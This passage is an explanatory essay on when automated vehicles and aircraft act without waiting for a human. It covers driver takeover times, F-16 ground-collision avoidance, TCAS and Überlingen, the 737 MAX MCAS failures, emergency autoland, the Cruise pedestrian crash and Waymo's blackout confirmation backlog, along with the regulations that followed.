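The car doesn't wait for the driver in two kinds of emergency. If a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves at once. If the car or its automated system has a severe fault, it can begin the fallback stop immediately, because a damaged system may not be able to keep driving for another 10 seconds.

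Unlike most veto windows, the 10 seconds require the driver to do more than press a button. A light touch on the wheel isn't enough, since it could be accidental. The car also monitors whether the driver is in the seat, belted and awake. If it can't confirm this, it prompts the driver to respond, as vigilance devices on trains do, and it must issue a takeover request if the driver doesn't respond for 15 seconds.

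If nobody takes over, the car may stop in a motorway lane. That is better than driving on in conditions it can't handle, but a stationary car in fast traffic still isn't safe. The 2023 amendments allow the car to change lanes during this stop, so it can reach the hard shoulder if there is one and traffic permits.

### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Half of the takeovers took less than about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had only been watching the road, and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The spread was much wider than these medians suggest:

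| What the driver was doing | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 2.0 s | 4.6 s | 25.8 s |
| Reading | 3.2 s | 6.1 s | 21.0 s |

Most drivers would therefore meet a 10-second limit, but the slowest would miss it by more than 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car that began its fallback stop after 10 seconds would come to a stop at about 19 seconds, before either of the slowest drivers took control.

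These drivers had no reason to hurry, and a simulator study of 26 people can't establish how often such long delays occur on real roads. In a review of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. An average drawn mostly from urgent tests is a poor basis for a time limit, though, because slow drivers are the ones who need the fallback stop.

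A driver who has taken the wheel may also not be ready to drive well. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that people needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation switched off at regular intervals. A driver could respond within 10 seconds, cancel the fallback stop and still drive badly through the next bend. Issuing the request well before a difficult stretch of road, and assisting with the steering for a while after the driver takes over, would help more than extending the limit to 40 seconds. A longer limit would not solve the problem because most drivers would still take over early.

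### Newer UN rules on assistance and automation

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. These systems monitor the driver's attention and generally have to alert a driver who looks away for about 5 seconds. If the driver ignores increasingly strong alerts, the car brings itself to a controlled stop. Regulation 157 lets drivers look away, so it gives them more time to respond, and the car has to handle hazards by itself until they do.

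In January 2026, a UN working party backed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, including vehicles with no driver to take over. It relies less on fixed takeover times and more on the manufacturer's safety case, with checks on how the vehicles perform after sale. Manufacturers can therefore give drivers longer to take over where they need it, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a given time is enough.

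The rules for emergency braking are changing more slowly. The original version of Regulation 152 covered only collisions with cars. The European Commission has drafted a change to make EU law refer instead to the later version, which also covers pedestrians and cyclists. The agenda in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026) listed the reliability of these systems for discussion in January 2026, after a workshop organised by a French expert.

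## Aircraft that take control to avoid a crash

A self-driving car can stop in its lane if its driver doesn't respond, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A system that takes control of an aircraft must therefore fly it, either for the few seconds it takes to avoid the ground or another aircraft, or all the way to a runway.

### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

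The US Air Force had already tried six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate, programme manager Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Warnings can't help an unconscious pilot, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014, flies the recovery itself:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. Satellite and inertial navigation show where the aircraft is on it.
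2. The computer reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of its highest points.
3. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright, pulled up at 5 g and climbed away.
4. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot flies that recovery.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

The system calculates time, because a fixed altitude can't suit every dive. Ignoring the time needed to roll upright and build up to 5 g, an aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$ loses a height of roughly

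$$h = \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

in a pull-up at $n$ times the force of gravity. At 250 metres a second and 5 g, it loses about 800 metres from a 60-degree dive but only 24 metres from a 10-degree dive. A system that always pulled up at 500 metres would be too late in the first case and would make low-level flying impossible in the second. Even so, the F-22 programme chose a preset altitude instead of the terrain scan.

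### Why acting late works as a human gate

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes tests that the system's designers used to find out how close to the ground pilots would willingly fly. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. Their anxiety ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

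Burns reported that pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set the system to act when a pilot would have only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. A competent pilot who could see the danger would normally have pulled up by then.

Suppose that one pilot faints during 10,001 dives. Of the other 10,000 pilots, 100 pull up with less than 1.5 seconds left, including one with less than half a second left. A system that acted at 1.5 seconds would interrupt 100 capable pilots to save the one who fainted. If it acted at half a second, it would interrupt only one capable pilot. Waiting filters out false alarms, as it does with late braking in cars. In this example, it raises the chance that the pilot needs help from about 1% to 50%, without anyone having to answer a question.

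The wait does little harm as long as the recovery still works, as with the overfilling tank. But the recovery has to be violent, because a gentle one would have to start while capable pilots were still deciding when to pull up. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a consensus among researchers that an acceptable intervention is "timely and aggressive".

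### Priorities and the pilot's override

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out in order:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must manoeuvre automatically to avoid the ground.

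The collision-avoidance system puts preventing collisions last, after two other rules. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, gives the first rule as manoeuvring only when reasonably certain that this won't make the situation worse. A crash that the system fails to prevent would have happened without it, but a bad manoeuvre can cause a new one. The second rule is to avoid interrupting pilots, because they turn off a system that keeps doing so, according to an introduction by the FAA VAIL Project.

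*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that pilots can end an automatic recovery at any time. As the recovery approaches, arrow-shaped marks on the display move together and a warning sounds. These cues let an alert pilot act first, but the last fraction of a second is too short for a pilot to veto the recovery. Pilots can also pull harder than the system does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g instead of the system's 5 and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone.

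A disoriented pilot who realises that something is wrong can start an automatic recovery early by pressing a control, which works like an "approve" button.

### How many pilots it has saved

In one rescue, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor called "recover" over the radio, but the student couldn't respond. The aircraft fell from an altitude of more than 3 miles to below 4,400 feet before the system rolled it upright and pulled up. Shapiro writes that the student would otherwise have died in less than four seconds.

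Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of its Israeli division gave these totals as minimums when she announced that Israeli F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older count.

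The company has an interest in reporting a high number of pilots saved, and nobody can prove that a particular pilot would have crashed without the system. But the claim is more credible because the system activates so late that few pilots could have recovered unaided. The count has already passed the 10 pilots that the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining life.

According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights before it entered service. If those recoveries were representative, that record would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is also best read as an estimate, since Lyons and colleagues give the same figure as a design goal, based on past accidents.

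### Where a late intervention is not enough

The argument for having the system act late depends on pilots flying as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. The marks on the display could also help them fly closer to the ground. More pilots who are able to pull up would then reach the last half second without having done it, and a failure to pull up would be weaker evidence that a pilot is in trouble.

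A pilot's inaction is also weaker evidence that the system should take control if the system's data is faulty. If the computer has the wrong position or map, the pilot may be doing nothing because there is no obstacle to avoid. The system therefore checks its data and should not act when it can't rely on it.

A single fault can disable both the pilot's instruments and the system that should protect a disoriented pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 which crashed in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off, and that its navigation system and Auto GCAS failed soon afterwards.

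Most civilian aircraft can't wait as long as an F-16 to take control, because certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, suggest that a small aircraft could act when an unaware, disoriented pilot had 4 to 10 seconds left. A capable pilot flying through a valley may still be planning to turn at that point. A system that can choose among several escape routes can wait longer than one that can only climb, because it may find a way around a mountain. Their experimental version rarely interfered during 61 hours of flying, but the tests found critical deficiencies in its software.

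### Airliners that tell the pilot what to do

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. It first alerts the pilots to any aircraft that may become a threat. If the danger grows, it gives a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends.

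The pilot normally flies the manoeuvre. LeClair and colleagues explain that the certification guidance assumes a 5-second response, and that advisories come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. Suppose an advisory comes 25 seconds before that point and tells the pilot of a level aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the aircraft builds up to that rate at a quarter of the force of gravity, the height it gains depends on the pilot's response:

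| Pilot's response time | Height gained by the closest point |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 460 feet |
| 10 seconds | About 340 feet |
| 15 seconds | About 210 feet |

If the other aircraft descends just as promptly, the separation doubles. The manoeuvre is gentle enough for passengers, but it has to begin much earlier than an F-16's recovery, at a point when many of the aircraft would miss each other without it.

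TCAS can't move the aircraft itself, so nothing happens if the pilot doesn't respond.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled or limited some of his equipment, including the visual conflict warning. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend.

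Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed. The Russian crew had already begun to descend, and kept descending when the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller's instruction would have separated the two aircraft if the cargo aircraft had stayed level, and the TCAS instructions would have done so if the Russian crew had climbed. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the crews, and TCAS could not take his instruction into account.

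The Russian crew's documents did not clearly establish which instruction took priority, and some of them treated the controller as the main protection against collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified its rule to state explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller stops trying to change that aircraft's path.

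A good reason to favour TCAS over a controller in the last half minute is that it updates its information about once a second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller has to notice the conflict and speak to each crew in turn. TCAS can't detect mountains, however, so a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground takes priority.

### Letting the autopilot fly the escape

Some newer airliners can follow a resolution advisory automatically, a feature Airbus introduced on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, it flies the climb or descent, and the pilot can disconnect it at any time. LeClair and colleagues note that a European standards body published requirements for such systems in 2014, including automatic control of engine thrust.

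The pilot can then override the autopilot's maneuver but doesn't have to fly it. This removes most of the reaction time and keeps a startled pilot from turning a small correction into a large one. It would not by itself prevent another collision like the one at Überlingen, because a crew determined to follow the air traffic controller could still disconnect the autopilot.

The case for automatic avoidance is stronger for uncrewed aircraft, because the pilot is on the ground and the radio link may add a delay. NASA describes an avoidance function that starts when the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system issues an advisory.

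The US Air Force has tested a system to prevent fighter jets from colliding in training. The aircraft share their possible escape paths, select a pair and act only at the last moment. The computer chooses among nine manoeuvres, one of which, "maintain", locks out the pilot's controls until the danger has passed. The lockout is needed because a pilot who turned during a coordinated escape could steer into the other aircraft. The developers also had to make sure that avoiding another aircraft didn't send a jet into the ground, and that avoiding the ground didn't send it into another aircraft.

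### An automatic action that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor signal activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The system could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in about 9 seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

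Suppose a pilot took 5 seconds to reverse 1 degree of each 2.5-degree movement. After three rounds, in less than a minute, the stabiliser would be 4.5 degrees from where it began, even though the pilot had vetoed each movement. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

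Two switches could have cut power to the stabiliser motor. A crew flying the same aircraft the previous day had used them, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But crews first had to recognise the problem, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The faulty sensor also set off a control-column shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested crews' responses to an unintended MCAS movement without simulating the other warnings that could accompany it. A congressional committee later reported that one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about 4 seconds.

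On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. This crew did use the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew knew about the system, but the override worked properly only if they used it early.

### What the redesign changed

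The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020 after Boeing had changed how MCAS starts, repeats and stops:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | One | Two; a disagreement of more than 5.5 degrees disables MCAS for the rest of the flight |
| Repetition | Could act again after each correction by the pilots | Acts once each time the nose gets too high |
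| Pilots' authority | Repeated movements could overpower the control column | Pilots can always keep enough control by pulling the column |

With two sensors, the computer can detect that the readings disagree but can't always tell which one is wrong, so it disables MCAS. This is acceptable because regulators judged the aircraft safe to fly without MCAS. It would be a poor choice for a system whose failure to act would cause a crash.

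The limit on repetition is at least as important as the second sensor. If both sensors gave the same wrong reading, MCAS could still act, but the pilots would have one movement to counter instead of a series. They would also have enough control to fly the aircraft before they knew the cause. The FAA also required simulator training, which many pilots had not received before the accidents.

### Counting the crashes a system causes

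LeClair and colleagues take a lesson from the 737 MAX for ground-collision avoidance: a developer can't justify such a system only by the crashes it prevents. They use a *risk ratio*:

$$R = \frac{\text{crashes beyond its reach} + \text{failed rescues} + \text{crashes it causes}}{\text{crashes without the system}}$$

Suppose a group of aircraft would have 100 crashes without the system. With it, 20 still happen in conditions the system doesn't cover, 5 happen despite its attempts to prevent them, and the system causes 10 new ones. The total is 35 crashes, a ratio of 0.35, or 65% fewer than without the system. Passengers may still object to the 10 new crashes, which would kill people who had been in no danger.

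For small aircraft, the proposal allows a failure to perform the rescue function no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. To put "do no harm" first, it sets stricter limits on false activations that create a risk of collision, allowing them no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours elsewhere.

The limits for false activations may still be too high. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in the 2019 fiscal year. If false activations occurred at the stricter limit and each caused a fatal accident, the system would roughly double that rate. The proposal therefore relies on pilots to stop nearly all of these activations in time. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to do so in clear daylight, but in cloud pilots would first have to check other instruments to find out whether the ground was really there.

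### Landing without the pilot

Emergency autoland lands the aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate Garmin's version, first certified in 2020, by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if it detects that the pilot is not responding, or after the cabin loses pressure.

The system chooses a runway based on fuel, weather, terrain and runway length. It tells passengers what is happening and broadcasts its plans to controllers and other pilots. After landing, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

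A pilot can cancel the automatic landing at any time with the autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel or the autopilot key on the panel. The flight displays show how to do this in case someone activated the system by mistake. The pilot has far longer to decide than an F-16 pilot does, because the aircraft first flies to an airport. If the pilot is unconscious and so doesn't cancel, the aircraft lands.

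The first reported emergency use of the autoland system from start to finish was on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The FAA and Garmin confirmed that the system had been active.

The radio broadcast reported an incapacitated pilot, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots were conscious. According to the company, the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system then started automatically. The pilots left it on because they were flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know what else might fail.

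By that account, the pilots could have overridden the system but chose not to. The landing is good evidence that the system can land an aircraft safely, but it doesn't show how reliably the system detects an unconscious pilot. Mistaking an alert crew for an incapacitated one did little harm here because controllers only had to clear the way for an aircraft already heading to the airport where it landed.

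## Driverless taxis that stop, pull over or ask a remote person

A driverless taxi can stop almost anywhere within seconds, whereas an aircraft that lands itself needs a runway. Since nobody is at the wheel, the taxi's computer has to work out where to stop and whether stopping will do more good than harm. A taxi that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, and one that pulls over may hit someone as it moves to the kerb.

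Both kinds of mistake have happened in San Francisco. In 2023 a taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, without asking anyone. In 2025 so many taxis stopped to ask for confirmation that they helped block the city's streets.

### What the car can do when it is uncertain

The car can carry on, stop in its lane, pull over, or ask a remote worker. The choice depends partly on how well it can still drive. Cruise (2024), a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, filed an engineering report with a California regulator that includes the company's five levels of technical fault:

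| Level | What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything needed for driving | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Enough to drive within stricter limits | Finishes the trip and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Driving, but less reliably | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Only part of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
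| 5 | None of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the fault, the fewer places the car can reach to stop. It stops in its lane only when it can't drive well enough to reach a better place. After a collision, though, even a fully working car may need to stay where it is, because someone could be under it.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7*, which contains the state's new rules for testing driverless vehicles, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A self-driving car that makes a fallback stop on a motorway ends in the same condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading because the risk doesn't have to be as low as possible. For example, a taxi can be stable and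 stopped in the middle of an intersection.

### Advice from someone who isn't driving

California's rules distinguish a *remote driver*, who steers, brakes and accelerates the car in real time, from a *remote assistant*, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the car does the driving.

The difference between remote driving and remote advice matters because radio links add a delay. If the video and the worker's command together take half a second to travel, a car moving at 40 km/h covers 5.6 metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while a remote driver reacts. A remote assistant's advice can arrive just as late without delaying braking, because the car's own computer controls the brakes.

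Waymo, which also runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each car stops and takes its turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may still request remote confirmation that it is making the safest choice.

Such a request is a consent gate, so a slow answer matters most if the car blocks traffic while it waits. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith recalls writing earlier that he did not know what Waymo's system does while it waits for an answer. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a suitable stopping place, he would class it as level 4 on the industry's scale, at which the car handles its own fallback. If it pauses in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 might be more accurate. He has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition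 needs a minimum standard.

Smith also raises the possibility that a remote assistant may be unable to help because the car's computer rejects everything the assistant suggests. If a car asks for help only when it is uncertain, it won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. The engineering firm Exponent later reconstructed what happened for Cruise. The times below count from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian, and the entry about remote workers comes from Koopman's combined timeline:

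| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | After the light has turned green for the cars, a pedestrian enters the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane, then stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres from the point where the taxi will hit her |
| −0.25 | The taxi's computer starts to brake and steer |
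| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its computer records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| By about 5 | Remote workers have live video and sound from the taxi |
| 5.8 | The computer detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the taxi |
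| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 6 metres further on, with the pedestrian still under it |

While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h. Koopman explains that the computer correctly predicted she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived, but relying on that prediction left little room for anything unexpected. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

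Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That fits poorly with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before the taxi needed to brake. Exponent is probably right that most human drivers would not have reacted in time, but a computer doesn't need the two or three seconds a person takes to respond to a surprise.

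### Why the taxi moved again

Cruise's software based its response to a collision on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was after a serious frontal collision, but it might pull over out of traffic after a less serious side collision.

The computer located impacts using its last record of where nearby objects were. Just before the taxi hit the pedestrian, she was so low and so close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The computer therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

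A second error then contributed to the movement. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the computer did not classify the position as a stopping place.

The taxi moved a second time because its computer had the wrong position for the pedestrian. The computer had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but that didn't matter, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. Better recognition of pedestrians would therefore not by itself have prevented the second movement.

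No remote worker could have intervened in the 0.05 seconds between the stop and the new movement. The taxi sent a three-second video clip within seconds of the impact, but by the time workers connected, it was already pulling over. In Cruise's interview notes, one worker described a pedestrian "flung onto hood" and audible bumps. A law firm that investigated for the company could not interview the workers to check this.

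The taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres if her legs had not made the wheels turn unevenly. The computer classified the uneven turning as a fault in the car. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but the taxi took another three seconds to come to rest. Hard braking from 12 km/h, the taxi's highest speed during the manoeuvre, would have taken less than one second.

### A fallback also needs a clear path

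A driverless car that pulls over after a collision is restarting, which calls for the same caution as restarting a press after someone has interrupted its light curtain. In both cases, a person may be present even if the sensors detect nobody. A driverless car's sensors also have poor coverage beside and under the car, where a person it has hit is likely to be.

The taxi had other evidence. Its computer had tracked the pedestrian for more than 35 seconds before it began to lose track of her, within a second of the Nissan's collision. It had detected an impact, and one of its cameras had her lower legs in view from the collision until the final stop. It would have been safer to assume that someone who had disappeared so close to the car might be under it. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

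Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from the remote centre before it moved. If workers had connected after 5 seconds and taken another 20 to look through the cameras, the taxi would have blocked one lane of a city street for less than half a minute. If nobody had answered, it would have stayed where it was. That is a good rule after a collision with a person, but a car on a railway crossing or beside a fire would need a different one.

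A remote check would work only if the worker could see under and around the car and had enough time to look. Otherwise the worker would just be approving the computer's guess.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's taxis

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driving software. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, so a fleet with Cruise's fault that drove as far might have had as many as six such collisions.

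Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. Cruise said that with the update, the taxi would have stayed still on 2 October. The formal notice, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), does not explain how the new software chooses a response, and it lists the cause of the defect as not reported, so it is hard to tell whether Cruise had fixed the general problem or only the form it took on 2 October.

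The remedy was never tested in driverless taxis on public roads. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the taxi had moved again. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operating. NHTSA had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved collisions. Three of those collisions caused injuries.

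Cruise also made poor use of its remote workers after the crash. They may have known within seconds that the taxi had moved with someone under it, but the company did not interview them until more than a week later. Its engineers used the taxi's data to work out overnight what had happened.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they also sent a surge of confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

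Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and said they had worked in smaller outages. As the blackout continued, the company suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals.

City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. First responders moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

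SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports more precisely that Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. One car could account for several of those stops. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

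Both accounts can be true. Waymo's cars could get through most dark signals and still cause serious trouble at the rest, since one stationary car can hold up everyone behind it. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and agreed that first responders were having to move too many cars. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could have handled.

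### How a short check becomes a long wait

Remote workers can quickly fall behind if cars send more requests than the workers can answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day, 40 requests arrive each minute and cars rarely wait long for a free worker.

Then a blackout raises the number to 200 a minute. After $t$ minutes, the number of requests waiting is

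$$Q = (200 - 80)\,t$$

so after ten minutes there are 1,200. If the workers answer in order, the newest request will wait

$$\frac{1200}{80} = 15 \text{ minutes}$$

before anyone looks at it. The result depends heavily on how far demand exceeds what the workers can handle:

| Requests a minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Few or none | Usually very short |
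| 100 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 200 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| 400 | 3,200 | 40 minutes |

Every worker still answers in 30 seconds, but the rate $r$ at which each car gets answers has fallen sharply. A company that tested one car at a time would not find this problem.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fell back to 40 a minute after the first ten minutes, the workers could answer only 40 old requests a minute on top of the new ones, and would need another half hour to catch up.

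The calculation leaves out the size of the fleet. A waiting car may not send new requests, so a real backlog would stop growing once most of the cars were stationary. It also leaves out that delays can create more requests. Smith noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, and a car that could otherwise have continued may have to ask how to get around a stopped taxi. Workers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which they can't do well if the system treats each request separately.

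Handling 200 requests a minute would take 100 workers, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Alternatively, the same 40 people could spend 12 seconds on each request instead of 30, but they would probably notice less and might start approving requests without looking at the scene properly.

### What to do without an answer

Waymo chose to reduce the need for confirmation. It said it was giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the invented example, where the cars send 200 requests a minute and the workers can answer only 80, the cars would have to settle at least 60% of cases themselves.

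This seems a better remedy than hiring enough people for the worst day, but it removes some human checks. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some intersections. A car that followed the four-way-stop rule there could drive into traffic that an officer had just waved through. Cars therefore need to recognise such exceptions and ask a remote person about them, while handling an ordinary dark signal alone.

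Waymo also told the hearing that it had given the dispatchers on its emergency line more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first. This could help a great deal even without more workers. If 20 of the 1,200 waiting cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and the company knew which ones, 40 workers could answer those 20 requests within about a minute.

A car waiting at a dark signal could also have a time limit. After 20 seconds without an answer, it could take its turn if its sensors gave it a clear view, or move out of the lane if they didn't. The same time limit would be dangerous after a collision, because a person might be under the car. What the car does when no one answers should therefore depend on why it asked. This default should also work without a network connection, because a power cut can disable mobile phone masts too. Smith could only speculate about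 whether that had happened in San Francisco, and Waymo's explanation suggests the backlog was the cause instead.

### California's 2026 rules

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began revising its rules in 2024 and adopted the revised version on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced several requirements relevant to the failures in the blackout. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

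The person who answers an emergency call must have *situational awareness* of the car, meaning they know where it is and what is happening around it. A quick answer isn't useful if that person can't help. But the 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars, so a company could meet it with a small separate team while hundreds of taxis waited for confirmation. An order to leave an area also has little effect if the car can't move until a remote assistant responds.

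For driverless testing and commercial service, a company's safety case now has to describe what makes a car ask for help and how long people take to respond. It must also give the average and maximum delays in the connection, with evidence that the system works despite them. These figures would be more useful if they covered a day when much of the fleet asked for help at once, since an average from ordinary days would hide the delays this causes.

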